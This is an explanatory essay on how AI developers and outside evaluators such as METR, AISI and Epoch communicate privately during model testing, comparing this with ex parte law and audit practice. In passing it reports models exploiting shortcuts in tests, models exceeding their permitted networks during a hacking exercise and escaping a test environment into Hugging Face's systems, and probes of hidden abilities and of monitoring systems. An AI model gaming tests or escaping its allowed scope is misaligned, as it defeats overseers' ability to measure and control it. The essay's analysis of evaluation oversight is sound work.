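# Rules for Private Contact Between AI Developers and Their Evaluators

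## Who tests AI models and what they discuss with developers

Developers, the companies that build advanced AI models, let outside organizations test those models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, often before public release. An evaluator is anyone outside the developer who runs such tests or checks the developer's safety claims. Throughout the work, the two sides discuss how to set up the model, what the results mean and how much the public may read. Outsiders see almost none of these discussions while they are happening. Courts, government agencies and financial auditors have long had rules about this kind of private contact, but AI testing has very few. It is still an open question which conversations the parties should record, disclose or avoid.

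### Three kinds of evaluator

Testing institutes are government bodies. The US has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Independent evaluators are non-governmental groups that work by agreement with the developer. They include METR, known for measuring how long a task an AI system can complete on its own, and Apollo Research, which looks for signs that a model hides its aims from the people running it. Auditors check a developer against something fixed in advance, such as a law, a standard or the developer's own published commitments. An organization's role can change from one job to the next. For example, when METR checks whether a model has crossed a threshold set by the developer, its work is close to an audit.

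After testing a model, an evaluator might advise the developer, publish the results, certify that the model meets some standard, or block its release. Most evaluators can only advise and publish. CAISI mainly advises. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement, lists information-sharing and voluntary product improvements among the purposes of CAISI's agreements, and reports that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The British institute also advises, and it publishes selected results but keeps its methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests, as the trade association techUK (2024) explained in the institute's early days.

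Independent evaluators rely more on publication, and they use it to disagree with developers. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covered the company's August report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

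Certification is harder because it requires a standard to certify against. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) judged the science too young for anyone to vouch that a system is safe. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, likewise finds that there are no technical standards for testing the most advanced models and that few organizations can do the work. The first audit laws are only starting to fill that gap. The British institute is not a regulator and cannot block a release, and developers in both countries submit their models voluntarily. An evaluator who wants a model changed before release therefore has to persuade the developer, mostly in private.

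### Five types of contact

What the two sides say to each other falls into five types:

- Technical help, such as advice on running the model or an explanation of how a safeguard works.
- Factual correction, where one side points out that the other has something wrong, say the version of the model tested.
- Argument about conclusions, where both accept the facts and dispute what they show.
- Bargaining over what is published, including deletions, wording and timing.
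- Talk of money, jobs or future access to models.

A single phone call can include all five, and the line between correction and argument is especially hard to enforce. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a case in which METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting shortcuts in the tests. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. A developer who told an evaluator "that run wasn't cheating" would be both correcting a fact and contesting the headline result.

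What evaluators and developers discuss also depends on the evaluator's job. Buck, who works at the research group Redwood and wrote about outside risk assessment on the forum LessWrong, separates work that generates facts, such as testing a model, from work that analyzes evidence, such as reviewing a company's case that its model is safe. Evaluators who generate facts mostly need technical help from the developer, while those who analyze evidence spend far more of the time arguing with the developer about its case.

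### One engagement, from agreement to renewal

Developers and outside evaluators reach an agreement, and discuss payment and publication, before any testing begins. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), its outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI offers all of them compensation, either as direct payment or as credit for using its models. Some decline it, and payment never depends on the result. OpenAI also reviews and approves what assessors publish, to check confidentiality and factual accuracy. Under the contract excerpts it released, the terms of the agreement are also confidential, so an evaluator may not be free to describe the rules it works under. Other evaluators, including METR, have negotiated different terms.

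Next, the parties agree on what to test. An evaluator may bring its own methods, repeat the developer's tests, or only review how the developer ran them, and the choice limits what it can find. When OpenAI prepared to release gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it wanted to know how dangerous a bad actor could make the model through further training. Few outside groups had the equipment to run that experiment, so OpenAI asked assessors to review its methods and results instead. This was a sensible use of their time, but it left OpenAI in control of the experiment. Developers sometimes supply test material too. When Britain's AISI tested the safeguards on GPT-5.5, its attackers worked through malicious queries that OpenAI had provided. AISI has tried to settle as much as it can beforehand. It described writing and approving its experiments, and even a draft of the report, before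 it received the model. It gave time pressure as the reason, but fixing a plan early also leaves less for a developer to negotiate later.

Evaluators and developers discuss the most technical detail when arranging access to models. Evaluators often need a version that the public never gets, with safeguards switched off or the model's written reasoning visible. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI shared non-public tools and details of their safeguards. AISI has also asked developers to guarantee that they will not log its test queries, because a developer that can read the queries can learn what the tests contain.

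Developers continue to help evaluators during testing. AISI wants regular technical discussions, before and during the work, with the staff who know the model best. OpenAI gives evaluators guidance on drawing out a model's full ability, and asks those measuring capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own coding agent. Such advice can change a score substantially. In one British cyber test, raising the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and the score was still rising when the model reached the higher limit.

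Some contact during testing is urgent and unplanned. On July 25, 2026, the British institute started a hacking exercise with live internet access, and on July 28 its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. Models had gone beyond the simulated networks they had permission to attack. The institute stopped the related tests and told OpenAI on August 3, according to an account OpenAI published the next day (OpenAI, 2026). Two of the 19 events involved an OpenAI model. A second tester, the security firm Irregular, had reported a separate incident on July 29. OpenAI then promised to review how it agrees with outside testers on scope, conditions for stopping and notifying each other when something goes wrong.

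Once there are interim findings, developers and evaluators begin to debate them. During the gpt-oss review, which ran for several weeks, OpenAI shared results and the assessors sent back recommendations. OpenAI published which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the rest, so readers could see some of what the private exchange had changed. In 2025 Anthropic sent METR drafts of a report on sabotage risk, the risk that its models might act against human interests on their own. METR asked follow-up questions and received further non-public evidence in writing and verbally, and both Anthropic's report and METR's review went through several revisions. The two organizations influenced each other, but someone who read only the final versions could not tell who had persuaded whom.

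Discussions of a draft report mix correction, argument and bargaining. Before publishing its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public facts could appear in the public report. A week before publication, METR sent them a draft to notify them, without giving them a right to approve it, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information they offered. Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could have withdrawn silently.

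Published reports may still leave out a lot. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the material could help other developers move faster. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions and tell readers whether its findings relied on redacted material.

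The prospect of working together again can affect every earlier step. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR acknowledged that its work relies on strong relationships with companies and that this affected its choices. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing in its account suggests that a company secured a better verdict. Still, an evaluator has little reason to exaggerate such an admission, so it deserves some weight. It also suggests that any rule about conversations will have limited effect, because future access can matter even if nobody mentions it.

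### Ex parte communication, and three ways to respond

Lawyers call private contact with a decision-maker an ex parte communication. In court, this means that one party communicates with the judge about the case, usually without the other side knowing. Congress extended the idea to federal agencies. The National Archives' text of the *Administrative Procedure Act* defines the term as any oral or written communication that is off the public record and made without reasonable prior notice to all parties, excluding requests for status reports. Such contact concerns the substance of the matter, and others with a stake in it have no chance to hear or answer what is said.

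The comparison with AI testing is loose, since an evaluator seldom makes binding decisions and a test has no opposing party. The reasons such contact is both useful and troubling still apply, however. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, described them in 2014 for agencies writing regulations. Private meetings allow more candor, and sometimes they are the only way people will share sensitive information. But some groups get more access than others, and an agency may come to rely on information that nobody else can check or rebut.

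There are three ways to handle a private contact. The parties can log it by keeping a dated record of who spoke to whom, on what subject, and what changed as a result. They can disclose it by giving that record, or its contents, to someone outside the engagement (the public, an overseer or a rival developer). Or a rule can restrict it by forbidding it, delaying it or sending it through a set channel.

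Restrictions, logs and public disclosure can each work without the others, though people tend to treat them as a package. ACUS advised agencies not to restrict private contact before they propose a regulation, while leaving them free to disclose it later. After the proposal, it would let the meetings continue but wanted agencies to publish who met, when and where, with a written summary of what they said. OpenAI's promise never to tie payment to results is a restriction that works without a log or public notice. An evaluator can keep a log on file, unread, until a dispute arises. METR's redaction statements disclose that a company removed material, which a log would also record, but don't list who asked for which cut.

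### Voluntary testing in late 2026

Developers and evaluators mostly make these choices themselves, because few laws require testing. In June 2026 the White House was still urging Meta to join other developers in submitting models for federal review (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*). The administration settled the details of voluntary hacking tests in August, but on the day this was reported, a White House official did not say how the government would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that the framework was still unpublished. At the end of that month, six companies signed a White House commitment that included independent audits. President Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody had announced a way to enforce it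 (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Britain's scheme is also voluntary, though its AI minister has declined to rule out legislation (eWeek, 2026, *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*).

A developer that volunteers for evaluation can withdraw, and the evaluator then loses the access its work depends on. Outsiders would have trouble noticing. METR (2026) limits knowledge of its work on unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to each model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when both people talking know which company built it. METR also warns its staff that even confirming they lack access to something reveals information. These are reasonable precautions with another company's secrets, but they mean that the public usually learns of an engagement from the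 resulting report, if one is published.

In such a report, the evaluator may give only a conclusion drawn from private evidence. Buck calls this "evidence-laundering", without meaning it as an insult. Readers cannot check the evidence, so they have to rely on the evaluator's judgment, including its judgment about what the developer told it in private.

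## How private contact can improve or bias a test

An evaluator who relies on private evidence has usually discussed it at length with the developer. Those discussions can make a test far more accurate, because the developer knows things about the model that outsiders could not work out. They can also make the result milder or less informative than it should be. A single conversation can do both, which makes it hard to write rules for this contact.

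### What evaluators gain from contact

Models often fail tests for reasons that have little to do with their ability. In its guidance on drawing out a model's full ability, METR (2024) separates "spurious" failures, which a tester could easily fix, from "real" ones with no obvious fix. If a model finds the right answer but submits it in a format that the test software rejects, counting that spurious failure makes the model look weaker than it is. In a test for dangerous abilities, underestimating a model is a worse error than overestimating it. The developer's engineers may well have seen the same fault before.

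Technical errors can keep a model from finishing a test. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, had this problem in July 2025 with Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes timeouts and network errors during a test of 48 very hard math problems. Epoch capped the length of each response, as xAI recommended, but 8 of the 48 attempts still hit errors. Epoch was short of time, so it sent those attempts straight to scoring, where they would generally count as wrong. Grok 4 scored 2%, or about one problem. When Epoch tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on an easier set, it marked 21 of 290 problems wrong after at least ten failed retries each. A later run had no such trouble, so the first score partly reflected the connection to Google's servers.

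An evaluator should consider which result a developer wants when deciding how far to trust its technical advice. On a math benchmark, the developer wants a high score and has a strong reason to help the evaluator get one. On a test for dangerous abilities, a high score can delay a launch, so the developer has less reason to tell the evaluator which setting produces one. The evaluator should therefore trust advice that raises a danger score more than advice that lowers it.

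Developers can also catch factual errors, including errors in the test itself. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of its FrontierMath benchmark to fix errors in 42% of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it corrected 135 problems and removed 12 more. A developer whose model is repeatedly marked wrong on a faulty problem has good reason to complain. But true corrections can still bias a result if they all move the score in the same direction. Suppose an evaluator makes ten mistakes, five that raise the model's score and five that lower it. If the developer points out only the five that lower it, the final score will be too high even though every correction was true.

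Some evidence exists only inside a developer's company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes two cases in which evaluators worked on a developer's premises. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how internal models had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outsiders testing a finished model could hardly have done either job. Even on site, the investigators at OpenAI could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

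### How contact can bias the result

A developer can shape the result before testing starts by narrowing the question, because it holds the data, logs and model access that an evaluation needs. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers therefore largely control what gets assessed, who does it, what becomes public and how people interpret the results. It adds that very short deadlines make it hard for evaluators to reach confident conclusions. A narrow scope can have an innocent reason, as in the METR pilot at Anthropic, which covered a small range of activity because it was a pilot. But readers will struggle to notice when an evaluation has left out a question, since every sentence in the published report may be accurate.

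Contact can also reveal what is in the test, and a developer could then train its model on the questions. Even without training on them, the developer could run the questions on several experimental models and keep the design that scores best. The score would then be a poorer guide to how the final model will handle new problems.

Criticism can weaken as the two sides exchange drafts, even when both act in good faith. The developer usually has more staff, knows the model better, and cares more about each unflattering sentence, so it can answer every point in detail. The evaluator has to decide whether each point is worth more argument, and may drop a valid criticism because defending it would take another week.

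The last mechanism is the hope of being invited back, the pressure that METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report*. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that third-party assessors in general may face "implicit pressure to avoid findings or disclosures" that could lose them access to later models.

### METR's October 2025 review of Anthropic

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gives an unusually full account of private contact. Anthropic had argued in its report that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, and METR agreed, with reservations. The review took about ten weeks, and a small METR team discussed the material with Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel.

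METR received three kinds of non-public evidence: existing documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. The documents included Anthropic's unredacted report, a critical review by one of Anthropic's own teams, and sample data from earlier tests of the model's behavior.

Many of the written answers came from what METR calls an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions its assessment depended on. METR asked Anthropic to confirm, for example, that nobody had trained the model to hide a relevant ability, that there was no known reason to think the model's written reasoning was misleading, and that METR's access was good enough to match the best performance seen inside the company. METR published the list but could not publish the answers or say which assumptions Anthropic had confirmed.

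To check those answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. This was a clever design because employees who don't know the company's official answers can't simply repeat them. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed only one person. That person's account showed no substantial inconsistencies with the checklist, but one interview is weak evidence for answers that readers cannot see.

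The follow-up questions did clearly help in one case, where they corrected the developer and made the review harsher. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model that is penalized for writing down bad intentions might learn to keep the intentions and stop writing them down. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of its report, and METR used the information in one of its more serious criticisms.

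Another exchange is harder to judge. METR briefly considered testing Anthropic's monitoring with its own examples of model misbehavior. It dropped the idea after consulting Anthropic's researchers, because the examples did not closely match the behavior the monitors were meant to detect. That decision may well have been right, but a developer that feared the result could have given the same reason, and outsiders cannot check whether the mismatch was as large as METR concluded.

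The same problem affects the review's main numbers. An earlier draft listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues with Anthropic's report, and the published version listed 9 and 3. By "significant", METR meant an issue that created real uncertainty about a claim without changing the main conclusion. The total fell from 23 to 12. METR explains that Anthropic's published report addressed many of the earlier issues, and that some of the remaining ones were new. So more than 11 of the original issues must have disappeared, through resolution, withdrawal or merging. Any of the following could have happened to one of them:

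- Anthropic fixed a weak argument or added evidence to its report, so the criticism no longer applied.
- Anthropic showed METR something private that answered the criticism, but its public report stayed as weak as before.
- METR had misunderstood something and withdrew the point.
- METR still believed the criticism but gave up on it, out of fatigue or concern for the relationship.

All four cases would lower the count in the same way. The first improves Anthropic's report. The second gives METR good reason to be satisfied, but not the public. The third improves METR's review, and the fourth makes it worse. Nothing in METR's account suggests that it gave up valid points. Anthropic had a right to check the review for confidential information before publication. It made no changes, and METR states that this check did not alter its conclusions or tone. That assurance covers only the final check,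 and most of the argument took place in the weeks before it.

To tell these cases apart, an outsider would need the draft that METR was criticizing and a list of the original issues. For each issue, the list would give METR's wording, how serious METR thought it was, Anthropic's reply, what happened next and why. If Anthropic changed the passage, a reader could judge whether the change answered the criticism. If METR dropped a criticism although the passage stayed the same, the list would give METR's reason. Such a record could not prove anyone's motives, because a reviewer who gave in could still write "the developer's explanation persuaded us", but it would give others a stated reason to dispute.

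METR did something close to this in March 2026, when it released separate reviews of two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated February 11 and March 3 (METR, 2026). Each review had an appendix on the process and on how the two reviews differed. METR recommended that readers use the first review, since it assessed the report as METR had originally received it. Because that review was tied to a specific version of the report, later persuasion could not soften its verdict.

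### The FrontierMath dispute

In the FrontierMath case, the private arrangement concerned funding and the test questions. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard, original math problems that Epoch commissioned from mathematicians and announced in November 2024. Its scores are most meaningful if the problems are new to the models. According to the LessWrong forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, contributors signed non-disclosure agreements, and Epoch told them not to email the problems or use certain online tools. On December 20, OpenAI announced its model o3, with a record score on the benchmark. Epoch's paper did not acknowledge OpenAI's support until then. The post complained that many contributors had not known about OpenAI's role, and that OpenAI reportedly had the problems and answers.

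Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI also had access to the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 that Epoch was still finalizing. OpenAI would get the questions in that set but not the solutions, so that Epoch could check whether a model does worse on problems whose answers the developer has never had.

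Epoch kept quiet partly because of its contract. It needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, which it requested before the November announcement but received only ahead of the o3 launch. But the contract allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, and Epoch had told only some of them. When it named OpenAI in December, it didn't say who owned the problems or who could see them. Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu replied to the LessWrong post that this was a mistake, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors.

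Besiroglu also disclosed that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Some commenters wanted the promise in writing, though one contributing mathematician doubted that this would help much, since nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the company had kept it. Others argued that training was the wrong thing to worry about, because OpenAI could use the problems to compare experimental models during development, which its rivals could not do. Besiroglu pointed out that OpenAI employees had publicly called FrontierMath a "strongly held out" test, but OpenAI could keep the problems out of training and still use them to compare models.

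It is harder to say whether the access distorted any scores. OpenAI had reported that o3 solved more than 25% of the problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the figure but could not vouch for it until Epoch had run its own test with a holdout set. In April 2025 Epoch published a score of about 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. Epoch offered ordinary explanations for the gap. OpenAI may have given the model better tools or more computing time, and it may have used a different set of problems (180 from an early version, against 290 in Epoch's own runs).

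Comparisons with the holdout set are more informative, and they give no clear sign of cheating. By the time of these tests, FrontierMath also had a harder section, Tier 4, with 48 private problems, of which Epoch kept 20 entirely from OpenAI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems across two runs, five of them from those 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives fuller figures for a later model:

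| GPT-5.4 Pro | Problems whose solutions OpenAI had | Held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

If OpenAI's access had inflated the scores, those in the first column should be higher. They are higher on the main set and lower on Tier 4, and neither difference is statistically significant. But the samples are small. With only 53 held-out problems, the gap on the main set would have to be roughly 15 percentage points to be significant on a standard test, so the comparison could easily miss a modest advantage. It also cannot detect any benefit from seeing the questions alone, since OpenAI had all 290 questions in the main set.

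Epoch changed its disclosure more than the deal itself, and OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of FrontierMath. Epoch's benchmark pages now disclose that access and OpenAI's funding of the benchmark. Epoch also promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to publish both. When xAI paid for the Grok 4 test, Epoch disclosed the payment and said it had signed no non-disclosure agreement and would publish whatever the result. For a newer benchmark of unsolved problems, Epoch offers paid access to the software that checks answers, and promises on its *FrontierMath* page to grant access uniformly and never exclusively.

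### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The AI cases cannot show how much an evaluator's ties to a developer change its verdict, because nobody has run the same evaluation under two different arrangements. Economists ran nearly that comparison with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants hired and paid the private auditors who measured their emissions for the state regulator. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly placed about half of 473 plants under a new system for two years.

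Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and a central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees. The average fee in the ordinary market was about 24,000 rupees, too little to cover a proper audit at most plants. Independent engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of the readings, typically within two weeks and without warning. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the rechecks.

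Under the old system, the audits were nearly worthless. For particulates, an important air pollutant, auditors reported only 7% of plants over the legal limit, while independent rechecks found 59% over it. About 73% of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the rechecks. Gujarat already had rules that should have prevented this. An audit firm could serve a plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify dishonest auditors.

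The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Plants responded by reducing their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution under the new one, so they could evidently have measured pollution properly under the old one too.

The trial changed who chose the auditors, how they were paid and whether anyone checked their work, but it did not restrict contact between auditors and plants. Auditors under both systems arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its pollution controls for the day. The results therefore don't show whether logging or limiting conversations would have helped. The researchers also introduced the four parts together, so the experiment could not separate their effects, though other evidence in the study suggests that the accuracy bonus helped in its own right.

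The trial gives good reason to recheck AI test results and to take control of payment away from the developer. It is less relevant to reviews like METR's, because a second team can measure the same chimney or rerun the same capability test more easily than it can recheck a judgment that a company's argument for its model's safety is good enough.

### Client pressure in financial audits

Financial auditors have to make that sort of judgment, and they argue about it with their clients in private. When an auditor finds a possible error in a company's accounts, it proposes an adjustment. The company's managers can record the adjustment or try to persuade the auditor to waive it, much as a developer tries to persuade an evaluator to remove a criticism from a draft.

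Waived audit adjustments seem to be a bad sign. In *The Costs of Waiving Audit Adjustments*, Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper linked waivers to material misstatements and to companies' incentives to hit earnings targets, using a large sample of audits inspected by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US audit regulator. These correlations do not prove that pressure caused the waivers, since a company with messy accounts might have more of all three. Outside scrutiny may also affect how many adjustments auditors waive. *The Impact of Changes in the Reporting Environment* examined 458 proposed adjustments from 163 audits that one large firm carried out in 2002. The firm waived a far smaller share than earlier studies had found. Auditors still negotiated with clients in private at the time, but they faced new oversight, and regulators had started to take more interest in the outcome.

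Experiments come closer to isolating the effect of pressure, though their results differ on which kind works. Smith School of Business describes one in which highly experienced auditors considered adjustments for a client in merger talks. In the milder version, managers asked the auditor to bear the talks in mind. In the stronger one, they said any further adjustments should be waived and tied the auditor's future work to the merger.

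A study reported by Newswise found that auditors under explicit pressure proposed smaller adjustments than those under weaker, implicit pressure. Past a certain point the effect reversed, and auditors who felt that the client was threatening their self-image as independent professionals proposed larger adjustments. A reanalysis of a 2003 experiment with American auditors gave similar results. By contrast, *Pressures on Audit Partner’s Negotiation Strategy and Decision Making* found that experienced auditors generally resisted explicit pressure but were more likely to accept aggressive accounting when the pressure was subtle. If that is right, a rule against threats would address the less effective kind of pressure.

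There is also evidence against the assumption that an evaluator must be agreeable to be invited back. *Auditor-Client Disagreements and Independence* (2014) asked experienced auditors to recall real disputes and found that clients' pressure tactics did not appear to affect whether the auditor made a concession. In most disputes where the auditor conceded nothing, the relationship was unaffected or grew stronger. Auditors may remember being firmer than they were, so I give this study less weight than the experiments.

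These experiments varied how hard the client pushed. They did not compare auditors who spoke to the client with auditors who didn't, so they support limits on pressure better than limits on contact. Timing may be one source of pressure that rules could limit. *An Investigation of Auditors’ Judgments when Companies Release Earnings before Audit Completion* notes that over two-thirds of US public companies announce their annual earnings before the audit is finished. It predicted that this would make negotiations over late adjustments more tense, because a correction would contradict a public announcement. A developer that announces a launch date while evaluators are still testing puts them in much the same position.

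## When ex parte law applies to model testing

In certain proceedings, US law bars anyone with a stake in the outcome from discussing the merits privately with the government decision-makers, whereas financial auditors routinely argue with their clients in private. Whether this ban applies to AI testing depends mostly on how the government uses the results. It does not cover the voluntary tests that CAISI runs today, but it could if Congress made those tests binding. It does not bind METR or Britain's AISI as evaluators, since neither is a US agency.

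### Formal and informal proceedings

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 divides most federal agency decisions into rulemaking and adjudication. In rulemaking, an agency sets requirements for the future, usually for a whole industry. In adjudication, it decides a particular matter, such as whether one company gets a license. Either can be formal or informal, and the law on private contact depends heavily on whether the proceeding is formal.

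A formal proceeding resembles a trial. An official presides over a hearing, the parties submit evidence and respond to each other's, and the agency must decide based on the record. The APA requires a formal proceeding only when another statute requires the agency to decide on the record after a hearing. In informal rulemaking, the agency publishes a proposal, invites written comments from anyone, considers them and issues a final rule. Informal adjudication has even fewer requirements, and an agency can sometimes complete it by sending a letter.

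In 1976, Congress restricted private contact in formal proceedings only, through the Government in the Sunshine Act (5 U.S.C. § 557(d)). The amount at stake does not determine whether a proceeding is formal. An informal rule can cost an industry billions of dollars, while a formal hearing may concern a single labor dispute.

### What section 557(d) forbids

The ban covers any "interested person outside the agency", as well as the agency's heads, its administrative law judges and any employee who can reasonably be expected to take part in the decision. According to the text published by the National Archives, neither group may start a private exchange with the other about the merits, or knowingly get someone else to start one.

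Congress intended the term "interested person" to be broad. It covers anyone whose interest in the matter is greater than the general public's, such as a competitor, a public official or a nonprofit group that follows the subject. The interest need not be financial. A member of the public who offers a casual opinion is not an interested person.

The ban on ex parte contact would probably cover independent AI evaluators. The closest precedent is *Electric Power Supply Association v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, a 2004 decision about "market monitors", private experts who watch regional electricity markets and report problems to the federal energy regulator. The regulator did not hire, pay or directly manage them. It wanted to talk to them privately, even about pending cases, and to put a conversation on the record only if it relied on what they said. It argued that the monitors were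 the functional equivalent of its own staff and that it needed their information quickly. The court rejected these arguments because the monitors plainly had more interest in the cases than the general public did, and an agency cannot set aside a ban that Congress imposed. METR would be in much the same position if it reported on a model to an agency that was holding a formal hearing about that model, even if METR was independent of the developer.

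"Relevant to the merits" also covers more than the facts in dispute, but it excludes procedural questions and general background about an industry. A developer could therefore privately tell officials how companies usually test safeguards, but not why its own model had failed if that failure was the subject of the hearing. The statute makes no exception for technical help or for correcting a mistake, two of the most useful kinds of contact in model testing. The developer would have to offer both on the public record or give the other parties notice.

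Some contacts are hard to classify, because a question about timing or a background briefing can be a quiet attempt to influence the result. The committees that wrote the law advised officials to treat doubtful cases as forbidden. The energy regulator once did this by putting summaries of borderline industry meetings into the record, and the court later found that this had cured any possible harm to the other side.

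An agency can choose when the ban begins, but the ban must start no later than the announcement of a hearing. If someone learns beforehand that the announcement is coming, the ban applies to them from that point, so a developer with advance warning could not lobby in the meantime.

If a forbidden contact happens, the official involved must put the written messages, a memo of the substance of any conversation, and all responses on the public record. Disclosure limits the damage but does not make the contact lawful. The agency can also require a party that knowingly broke the rule to show why it should not lose its claim, so far as that is consistent with the interests of justice. This sanction applies only to parties, so a rival or an evaluator outside the case could break the same rule without risking the loss of a claim.

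### Five cases, 1959 to 1982

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to agencies, dealt with private contact well before Congress acted. *Sangamon Valley Television Corp. v. United States* (1959) concerned a television channel that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was considering moving from Springfield, Illinois, to St. Louis. Harry Tenenbaum, who ran a St. Louis station and hoped to get the channel, visited the commissioners one by one in their offices. He also treated each of them to lunch at some point and gave them all turkeys two years in a row.

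Seven weeks after the deadline for comments, he also sent each commissioner a letter arguing that the channel would reach 166,700 more homes in Illinois from St. Louis than from Springfield. His opponents' main argument was that the move would deprive Illinois of its fair share of service, and they could not answer his figure because they did not know he had sent it. The FCC moved the channel to St. Louis ten days after the letter.

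The FCC argued that private approaches did not invalidate its decision because it had been making a rule. The Justice Department, representing the United States in the same case, disagreed, and the court agreed with the department. The court held that fairness required the agency to conduct the proceeding in the open because, regardless of its label, it settled "conflicting private claims to a valuable privilege". The FCC had also broken its own deadline for comments, which was a second reason to throw out the decision. The court learned of the contacts only because Tenenbaum testified to a congressional subcommittee, after the judges had upheld the FCC once.

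In *Home Box Office Inc v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977), the D.C. Circuit extended this reasoning to a rule for a whole industry. The FCC had restricted the films and sports events that pay-cable channels could show, to stop them from outbidding free television. When the court ordered the FCC to list its private contacts, the list ran to more than 60 pages and involved virtually every party to the case. In the nearly five months between the end of oral argument and the adoption of the rules, broadcasters met FCC personnel about 18 times, cable companies nine times and public-interest groups not at all. Even with the list, the judges could not tell what most of these people had said.

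The court found it intolerable that there might be one record for the public and another for the FCC and insiders. It called informal contact the "bread and butter" of administration and generally allowed it until an agency proposed a rule. After that, officials were to refuse to discuss the matter with interested private parties. If a contact did occur, they had to put a record of it in a public file immediately. Judge MacKinnon agreed with the outcome but thought the rule too broad. He would have limited it to cases where companies compete for a valuable privilege, or where an agency treats competing businesses differently and large sums are at stake.

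A panel that included MacKinnon took his view later that year in *Action for Children's Television v. FCC* (text on Justia). A campaign group had asked the FCC to restrict advertising in children's programs. The FCC's chairman met the broadcasters' trade association, as his predecessor had met the campaigners, and the FCC decided to let the industry regulate itself for now. The court held only that the *Home Box Office* rule did not apply retroactively, but the judges also explained why they thought the rule was a mistake. They asked why, if officials had to disclose every private contact, they should not also have to disclose the newspaper editorials they read and their thoughts in the evening, or take a lie-detector test to check that their summaries were complete. Like MacKinnon, they would have limited the rule to competition for a valuable privilege, because there the risk of unfair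 advantage outweighs the burden on officials.

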